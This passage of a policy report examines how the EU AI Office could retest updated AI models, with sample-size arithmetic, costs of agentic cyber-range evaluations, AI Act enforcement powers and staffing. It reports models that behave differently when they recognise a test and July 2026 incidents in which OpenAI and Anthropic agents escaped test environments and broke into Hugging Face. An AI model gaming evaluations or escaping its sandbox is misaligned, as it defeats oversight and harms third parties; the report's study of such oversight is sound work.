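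A team that has the weights can run the model without the provider watching, study its internal workings, or train it further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so the team needs several AI chips just to run it. The weights are also worth stealing, and *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) lists the European Commission among recent targets of AI-assisted cyberattacks. For most evaluations, it would be safer to leave the weights on the provider's servers and work there, which the regulation allows.

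The best starting point for testing the May update would be API access to the old and new versions, both without safeguards, along with the company's records. Companies regularly withdraw old models, so the Office should ask providers to keep the version described in the current Model Report available for testing.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of a set of risky requests, and the team wants to know if the new one does so 15 per cent of the time. The team accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists. It also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of independent trials it needs on each version is approximately

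n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent level and the 80 per cent power. In this case

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

The number grows quickly when failures are rarer, even if the rate still rises by half.

| Old rate of harmful answers | New rate | Trials on each version |
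|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 780,000 |

In every row, the team would expect roughly 70 to 80 harmful answers from the old model and 100 to 120 from the new one. It needs about that many to tell the two models apart, so when failures are rare it has to ask far more questions. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, the team needs about 30,000 trials just to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Teams therefore write difficult requests that make failures more common. If the old model fails on 10 per cent of those requests, 680 trials are again enough, but the result no longer shows how often ordinary users would meet the problem.

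The trials must also be independent. If the team sends 68 requests ten times each, and answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 680 answers contain only as much information about the failure rate as about 124 independent ones (680 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). Sending the same requests to both versions recovers some of the loss, because an unusually hard request will be hard for both.

Running many tests creates false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). A simple remedy is to rerun, with fresh requests, any test that shows a change.

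### What it costs to test agents

Asking a model a short question costs between a fraction of a cent and a few cents, so 680 trials on each version are affordable. Agent runs cost more because each takes many steps. In 2025, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 a run, for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a comparison of nine models on tasks such as programming and customer service.

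The hardest tests now cost around a hundred times as much. One is AISI's Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for a model to attack) that represents a company doing sensitive research. The model has to obtain an administrator's password hash. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

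At $168 a run, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 10 to 15 per cent would take 680 runs on each of two versions and cost $228,000, which nobody could afford after every update. A team can afford to look for large changes, since detecting a rise from 30 to 60 per cent takes about 40 runs on each version, or about $13,000 for both.

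These prices cover only the model's computing. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). People also have to check the records of the runs, and a single run can involve tens of millions of tokens.

### From scores to a judgement

If the new version of the fictional company's model seems to give more harmful answers, a specialist first reads them to check whether it is only answering harmless requests that the old version refused. If the rise is real, the specialist varies the requests to find out how far the change extends, for example by using another language, splitting the task into small steps or letting the model try again after an error. The specialist must also judge whether the answers would help an attacker, because many automated tests count a confident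 but wrong recipe as harmful even though it would fail in a laboratory.

The team then checks whether the provider's safeguards would stop the new behaviour in the public version. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the methods that had defeated its earlier safeguards and added new automated attacks. The Office could do the same, since a filter that blocked earlier attacks may not work on a retrained model.

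The team can judge the results against the Model Report. Suppose the company has defined a risk tier that begins when the model solves half of a set of expert hacking problems, and the report records a score of 30 per cent. A new score of 45 per cent is still below the tier, but it closes three-quarters of the gap. The Office could reasonably ask for an updated report, because a little more computing power or a better tool might be enough for the model to reach the tier.

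The judgement also depends on how well real networks are defended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, wrote that the Zero Energy results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But based on the security practices the NCSC commonly finds, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. The AI Office would need similar knowledge from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which already supports the Office's parent department in the Commission.

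A usable write-up should state the exact version, the date, the safeguards in force, the tools, the token limit, the number of runs (including failed ones) and what the team did not test. AISI disclosed that a configuration error had let the models reach internal parts of the Zero Energy network that AISI had meant to protect, though the models still had no passwords. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to correct this and test models from both outside and inside the network. A provider challenging a finding by the Office would look for this kind of error.

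### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI published its test results within six days, and two days later the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the risks, according to Farrell.

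AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other test used The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

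The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in.

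EU bodies had no access at the time. Anthropic offered it to ENISA in late May, and on 1 June the Commission confirmed productive meetings about "potential future access" (CNA, *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic*). According to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, the parties had not settled how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. US restrictions on foreign use then complicated the talks. On 10 September the Commission said that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, the successor model, and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that access came three months after Mythos 5's release to selected partners. By then ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to Gouin-Peyrot's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

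| Date in 2026 | UK institute | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Tests Mythos Preview | No access |
| 13 April | Has published its results | No access |
| Late May | Already has access | Anthropic offers ENISA access; talks begin on the terms |
| 2 August | Still relies on companies' consent | The AI Office gains the power to demand access |
| 10 September | Reportedly has no access to the newer Mythos 5.1 | ENISA is testing Mythos 5 but has no access to 5.1 |

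Britain's six days and the EU's five months are not a direct comparison of how quickly each can test a model. AISI published six days after the announcement, but it had begun testing before then and had been building cyber tests since 2023. The AI Office's safety unit had technical staff, but they could not test the model without access to it. ENISA is a separate agency from the AI Office, and the talks about its access were linked to Glasswing, whose members use the model to repair their own systems. The case shows the value of early access and ready-made tests, but very little about how well the AI Office would test a model once it had one.

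The British arrangement also has a weakness, which is that AISI has to accept a developer's refusal to give it access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either. Since August the AI Office has been able to challenge a refusal legally, at least for a model on the EU market, but ENISA's partial access appears to have come from negotiation.

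Mythos Preview also changed while keeping the same name. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic had given its partners this newer version, so the results published in April understated the capabilities of the model those partners had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the two versions had confused the public debate. Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they were looking at the early version's scores.

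The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 37 per cent of the time with ten attempts each. The first completions of Cooling Tower are further evidence of a real improvement. A team that had retested only The Last Ones would have had good reason to run it another 30 times.

### Why a result can mislead

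Some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. To counter this, evaluators make tests resemble real work, compare the results with records of actual use, and read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test. If they have access to the weights, they can also train the model briefly on the task. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably already had the ability. None of these methods is conclusive, and a good score for behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than a demonstrated ability to do harm is of danger.

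A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's standard cyber suite on every attempt. AISI expected the Zero Energy test to last through 2026, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Evaluators respond by building harder tests and counting partial progress, such as the number of steps completed in an attack. They can also compare time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but the newer model typically finished in a little over a third of the time, at about 40 per cent of the cost.

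A model may have seen a public test during training. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws before, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently published flaws. The Office would need its own unpublished tests for the same reason. It should also check the records of each run to see whether the model looked up the answer instead of working it out.

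**Tools and computing power.** AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its standard suite to compare results over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and all six on every attempt without it. Tools can matter as much. The security company XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws, and the model's performance fell more without the running system than without the source code. Evaluators can run one test with a fixed token limit and fixed tools to compare versions, and another with a high token limit and the best tools to estimate the most the model can do. Even the second result is a minimum. AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a skilled person guiding the model might get more out of it.

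### Quick retests or deep ones

The Office could retest every change it learns of with a small standard set of tests, or examine a few changes thoroughly. Suppose 15 providers each make one notable change a month, and each retest includes ten agent runs at $168 each. The runs would cost about $300,000 a year (15 × 12 × 10 × $168), and short questions would add little to the cost. If each retest contained ten separate comparisons at the 5 per cent level, there would be about 90 false alarms a year if the models' behaviour had not changed. Repeating the tests that raised alarms, with fresh requests, would reduce that to four or five.

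Quick retests catch changes that nobody expected to matter, and they provide a record of each model to compare later versions with. But they find only what the standard set measures, and as models saturate the tests or learn to recognise them, a long run of normal results can give false reassurance. A thorough evaluation can discover a new kind of danger, but if the Office did only a few a year, most versions would go untested, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint might have been one of them.

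Most of the work is in building good tests, and rerunning them takes little time. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, but it tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Tests built for a thorough study of one model can therefore serve as quick checks on many later models.

Legally, the Office can run quick retests through public services as often as it likes, while an Article 92 evaluation is a formal procedure. It therefore makes sense to run a quick retest after every known change, and to reserve Article 92 for large retrainings, powerful new tools and results that the provider can't explain. A few thorough evaluations of models that passed their quick tests would show whether those tests still work. Because the public versions have safeguards on, quick retests will miss some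 gains in underlying ability unless providers agree to supply a version without safeguards for routine testing.

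## Demanding information, ordering changes and imposing fines

A worrying test result does not by itself oblige a provider to do anything. If the provider is unwilling to act, the Commission has to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act to get answers, a repair or a withdrawal. It can also fine providers for breaches under Article 101. A case would normally begin with a conversation between engineers and become more formal only if the provider resisted. Each step takes time, and the model may change again in the meantime. DeepSeek, for example, has released a new version about every two months.

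| Step | Who does most of the work | Time it may take |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Engineers, with a case handler to keep the record | Days or weeks |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A lawyer and a case handler to draft it; engineers to write the questions and check the answers | About six weeks for a reply, then several weeks to assess it |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Engineers and subject specialists, with a lawyer | Weeks if the tests already exist, months if not |
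| Ordered measures (Article 93) | Lawyers to write the order; engineers to specify the repair and check it | Normally at least 10 working days for the provider to respond, plus drafting |
| Fine (Article 101) | Lawyers and case handlers, with engineers to explain the evidence | Probably one to two years |

These times are rough estimates based on the legal minimum periods, the requests sent in 2026 and the Commission's cases under the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms).

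### Dialogue and requests for information

The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers "a first tool of choice" and may use formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. An engineer at the Office can ask an engineer at the company why a model has begun to refuse fewer requests, and may get an answer the same day. A case handler, the official who manages a file and its deadlines, should keep a record in case the Office later needs to show what the provider told it. The provider can decline to answer, because fines for not answering apply only to formal requests.

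Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that a provider must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state in each request its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Lawyers should draft the request, but engineers should write the questions. For example, they could ask for the date, version and results of every lighter evaluation since February, which the Office's engineers can check. If they ask only whether the provider has materially changed its model, the provider can answer no.

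It is less clear what happens if a provider ignores a request. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for failing to comply with one, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that a company would risk a fine only after the Commission had sent another request. Mondaq describes a similar distinction for AI systems, as opposed to models, between a "simple" request, which a company may ignore, and a request by formal decision. If the Office follows the same practice for models, an uncooperative provider could gain several weeks, and perhaps release another version, before it risked a fine.

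The Office also has weaker powers over models than over the products built on them. In July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission reserved the right to interview company staff during investigations. According to Mondaq, this right comes from Article 75a, which applies to AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision and also allows inspections of a company's premises. Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission neither power. The Office may therefore find it easier to investigate a change to a chatbot than a change to the model behind it.

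### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information under Article 91 about three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to Monday 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so probably saw one. Mondaq's date of Saturday 29 August is too late, because on Wednesday 26 August Euractiv published an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman confirmed the requests the same day.

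On the weekend of 29 August, Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported. Mondaq may have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of the requests.

The requests covered two subjects. On safety and security, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how providers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
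- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model once the public has it.

The questions on copyright went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, but the Commission has not said how many got the safety questions. Euractiv and Mondaq apply that figure to the copyright requests, while The Star applies it to all requests. These reports could both be right if, as Mätzler describes, the Commission sent a general request and added questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 such providers, and Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked all of them because it was already in close dialogue with some.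 The safety questions therefore probably went to fewer than 15 companies.

On 11 October, seven weeks after the requests went out, the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The reported question about monitoring was about how people use a model, not how its provider changes it. To learn about unreported changes, the Office would need to ask the provider for its own record of them.

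### Repairs, restrictions and recalls

If the answers are inadequate or suggest a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission is also setting up its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out the three kinds of measure that the article then allows. The Commission can require a provider to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls all of these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with one.

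Risk-reduction measures depend on the Office's engineers. If an update has made a model much better at hacking, lawyers cannot order the provider to add safeguards until the engineers have completed an evaluation. Article 93 does not explicitly require an evaluation before the Commission orders a withdrawal, only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". But the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal in court without strong technical evidence.

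When an update to an online model is harmful, the most practical order would often be to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about 24 hours. This would let people keep using the model while the provider worked on a repair. Such an order would achieve much less for a model with public weights, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and end the matter without a fine. This is probably quicker than a contested case, but engineers have to check that the promised measures work and still work after the next update.

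Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie case that the provider has broken the rules. This is the only formal step that seems fast enough to stop a dangerous update within days. However, a provider might contest such an order because the AI Act's articles on model enforcement do not mention interim measures.

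### The provider's defence and the fine

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general rules on product safety checks. RGPD's *Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* explains that providers must be told about measures against them, can give their views and can challenge the decision. Under those rules, a company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent.

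The procedure for a fine is longer. The Commission may open proceedings, but it can use its other powers without doing so. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can then ask to see the Commission's file. Officials must protect the business secrets in that file, which may include rival companies' secrets, and weigh each disputed document separately. If a file held 3,000 documents and each took 20 minutes, the work would take 1,000 hours, more than half a year for one person. Engineers can help judge which technical details are sensitive, but lawyers and case handlers do most of this work.

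The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage sets the maximum for providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

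The Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. That could be difficult if a series of small updates has added up to a large one. The provider could argue that it followed a reasonable reading of the Code, which does not explicitly say that small changes should be counted together. The Office would have a stronger case if it had told providers beforehand how it interprets the rule.

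The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time in court. The version that caused the problem will probably be out of use long before the deadline, so it matters that the Commission can reopen a closed case if a model's systemic risks change significantly. A provider that settles a case over one version cannot assume the settlement protects a retrained one.

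### The break-ins of July 2026 and the dispute over testing

The first serious test of these powers concerns events inside companies rather than a released update. In July 2026, two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found no effect on other customers' models or data, according to Hardwareluxx. In Anthropic's three cases, a configuration error at Irregular, a company helping with the tests, gave the models internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

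The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complaining about the OpenAI case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission officials said they had heard from both companies before the public did, so the complaint applies better to Parliament than to the AI Office.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers such tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission tells companies that research and development before release are not subject to the Act. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and limit risks that may come from developing a model, and the Code applies this duty to the whole lifecycle, including before release.

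A Commission official said the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported. This policy is sensible, but it is hard to find support for it in the Act. The exclusion for testing depends on whether a company has placed a model on the market, and a model that breaks into another company's servers has not been offered to anyone. The exception for real-world testing does not fit well either, because it is meant for companies that deliberately test a product outside the laboratory.

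The Commission would have a better argument if it focused on what the companies did before the tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a company would be in breach if it ran a dangerous test without adequate precautions, whether or not the model escaped. But the exclusion also covers testing, so a court would have to decide how far Article 55 limits the exclusion.

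The argument is stronger for a model that is already on the market. The Next Web reported in July that developers had ranked GPT-5.6 Sol on a public leaderboard, which suggests that people outside OpenAI were already using it. If so, OpenAI could not easily describe a test of Sol as testing before release. The Commission's broad reading of "model" also supports the argument, because it treats a retrained version as the same model. Internal tests of an update would then take place after the model's first release, so the exclusion might no longer apply. The Commission does not appear to have made this argument publicly, and the argument would not cover a wholly new model.

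Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, considers the related case of a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers such use, unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research, but arguably doesn't cover research and testing before internal use begins. A company whose staff used an unreleased model for everyday programming would therefore have a weaker claim to exemption than one that was only testing it. Pistillo treats the question as open, and only the Court of Justice can settle it.

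### The planned investigations

Virkkunen announced at a summit in Dublin in October that the Office had sent requests for information. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how the two providers had since changed their risk assessments. According to KultureGeek, it had sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November, about six weeks after the announcement.

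On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission had announced no proceedings by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

Opening proceedings would mainly signal that a fine was possible and commit lawyers and case handlers to the case for a long time. It would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. By the time OpenAI's replies arrived, Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The Office would have to investigate what happened in July while also checking whether the newer models and test environments had the same problems.

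### How long Commission cases take

The Commission has not yet completed a case against a model provider. Its cases under the Digital Services Act are the best available guide, because the same department, DG CONNECT, handles them. The first, against the social network X, began in December 2023, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Sends Information Request to 17 Tech Firms Including Amazon, Apple, Meta*. The last column of the table below shows how many versions a provider would release during each case if it released them at DeepSeek's pace.

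| Case | Opened | Outcome | Length | New versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, rewards for watching videos | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 3.5 months | 2 |
| AliExpress, part of the case | 14 March 2024 | Binding commitments, 18 June 2025 | 15 months | 8 |
| TikTok, advertising records | 19 February 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 December 2025 | 21.5 months | 11 |
| X, part of the case | 18 December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 23.5 months | 12 |

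The Commission sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024, seven months after opening the case, but took almost 17 more months to reach a decision. Some of that time went on X's defence, and political caution may also have added to the delay. This suggests that hiring more engineers would not by itself make fines much faster. If a case against OpenAI opened in December 2026 and took as long as the one against X, it would end in late 2028.

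The TikTok Lite case was much quicker because the company suspended the rewards within days and then promised not to bring them back in the EU. A case about a harmful model update could plausibly end the same way, since a provider can reverse an update without giving up the whole product. That is less likely when the dangerous ability is also what customers pay for, such as skill at programming.

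These are only a few cases, all from the first years of a new law, and later ones may be faster. But cases about AI models could be slower, because the Commission would have to prove technical claims about products that few outsiders understand.

### Early enforcement or cooperation first

In the summer of 2026, researchers, campaigners and several members of the European Parliament signed an open letter urging the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk. They wanted the Office to act as soon as concerns arose. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, likewise told The Next Web that companies should prevent harm, not just correct it afterwards.

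If the Office spends two months in dialogue before it sends a formal request, it may receive answers about a version that the provider has already replaced. Providers may also take dialogue less seriously if formal action never follows. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the break-ins, but the Office still found that it needed formal requests.

The argument for cooperation is that the Office depends on providers, who are the first to know when a model has changed and who decide whether the change is material. If each candid answer led to an investigation, their lawyers would probably advise them to disclose as little as possible. Formal cases also take up the time of a small staff. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, notes that officials have little experience and that scientists do not agree on how to prevent large-scale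 harm. Losing an early case in court, for example over testing before release, could weaken the Office's position with every provider.

The United States might also retaliate, since most of the leading providers are American. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government could treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with earlier EU action against technology companies. Weeks after the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under another digital law, adding to the tension. The US could also restrict European access to American models. It used export controls to restrict an Anthropic model in 2026, though for security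 reasons.

However, this risk depends on which power the Office uses. A fine or a ban on a leading American model would attract far more attention in Washington than a request for test results. The Office can also reduce the appearance of bias by asking American, Chinese and European companies the same questions, as it seems to have done in August.

The Office should probably request information early and take longer to impose fines. When it has good reason to suspect a dangerous change to a model, it could allow a few days for dialogue and then send a narrow formal request with a short deadline, while its engineers run their own tests. If the tests confirm the danger, the Office could ask the provider to commit to restoring the earlier version, and make that commitment binding. It would need interim measures only if the provider refused. It could fine the provider later for a serious breach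 or misleading answers, without delaying the repair.

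## How many staff the work requires

The two units that do most of the model supervision, Regulation and Compliance and the AI safety unit, together have about 72 people. This total takes some work to calculate because the published counts differ and several announcements of new posts describe the same posts.

### How many people the Office has

Longterm Wiki's *EU AI Office* gives a headcount of 100 for February 2024, a month after the Commission created the Office. This was probably the planned number, because Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted only about 85 staff that December, about 30 of them working on the AI Act. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the Office had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025 and meant to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In July 2026 a Commission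 official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, no more than 20 above the autumn 2025 figure.

Reports from mid-2026 differ on how many people work in the AI safety unit. The Next Web reported 36, and the Croatian news site tportal, drawing on Politico, reported 37. The official who spoke to Soares said 38. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen told Parliament there were over 40. A few arrivals and departures could explain the differences, and so could different ways of counting temporary staff.

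The official's figures are the most useful because they cover both units, with 34 people in Regulation and Compliance and 38 in AI safety. The total of 72 is also only one more than the 71 in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Touzet told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, but Regulation and Compliance also has enforcement duties, so she may have counted only the safety unit.

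### The new posts and the AI Omnibus

The Office is set to gain about 40 staff. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported plans for 53 more staff. In July 2026 McNeil reported an expansion of 38. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) then advertised about 40 contract jobs for 2027. These figures almost certainly overlap, so adding them together to get more than 130 would overstate the increase.

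The financial statement attached to the AI Omnibus proposal, in the version held by the Council of the EU, explains the first two. The Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would take 53 full-time equivalents. It planned to move 15 people from other work and hire 38. The 15 are:

- five officials
- five contract staff with legal and procedural skills
- three contract staff for an EU-level sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI systems under supervision before selling them
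- two people to manage IT tools.

The 40 or so advertised jobs are probably the 38 new posts, rounded up. Soares reports that the 38 posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the job advertisement includes the same condition. The financial statement included money for half a year of work in 2026, but applications did not close until 8 September and the jobs are for 2027, so enforcement probably began without most of the new staff.

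If the Commission fills all 38 posts and nobody leaves, the Office will have about 183 people. About 110 of them will be in the two units, since the advertisement says the new posts are mainly for those units.

The Commission justified the posts by the need to supervise AI systems, not to monitor changes to models. The Omnibus made the Office responsible for systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. According to the financial statement, the Office will have to examine the documentation, data and sometimes the source code of high-risk systems. It will also oversee tests in real conditions, deal with serious incidents and complaints, and impose penalties. The Office will have to carry out any outside assessment that the Act requires before these high-risk systems go on sale.

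National authorities keep some of this work, including supervision of systems used by border control authorities and financial institutions, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Office takes on the rest in stages. It began enforcing the bans on certain uses of AI and the transparency rules for the systems it supervises in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules on high-risk systems apply from December 2027, when many of the new staff will still be learning the job.

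In the November 2025 financial statement, the Commission described existing staff levels as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", meaning it thought it had enough people to supervise models. It wrote this before its enforcement powers took effect and before the break-ins of 2026. The Next Web reported that five members of the European Parliament disagreed in a letter of 18 May 2026, warning that the Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting criticism of the resourcing in October.

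The Omnibus could leave fewer people to work on models. It creates enough work for 53 people but adds only 38, so 15 existing staff have to leave other work undone. But testing a company's chatbot also reveals something about the model behind it, and the job advertisement lists evaluating general-purpose models among the new technical specialists' tasks, so some of the 38 will help with model changes. The Commission has not published how it will divide the new staff between models and other work.

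### The British and American institutes

Britain's AISI, the usual comparison, had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Mint reports that by September 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, and that the British government gave AISI £240 million in 2025. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Mint puts its budget at $10 million a year but gives no headcount.

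| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145 | About 250 | No figure reported |
| Technical staff | Most of the 38 in the AI safety unit, and some elsewhere | More than 100 | No figure reported |
| Budget | €46.5 million at the start | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Enforces a law like the AI Act | Yes | No | No |

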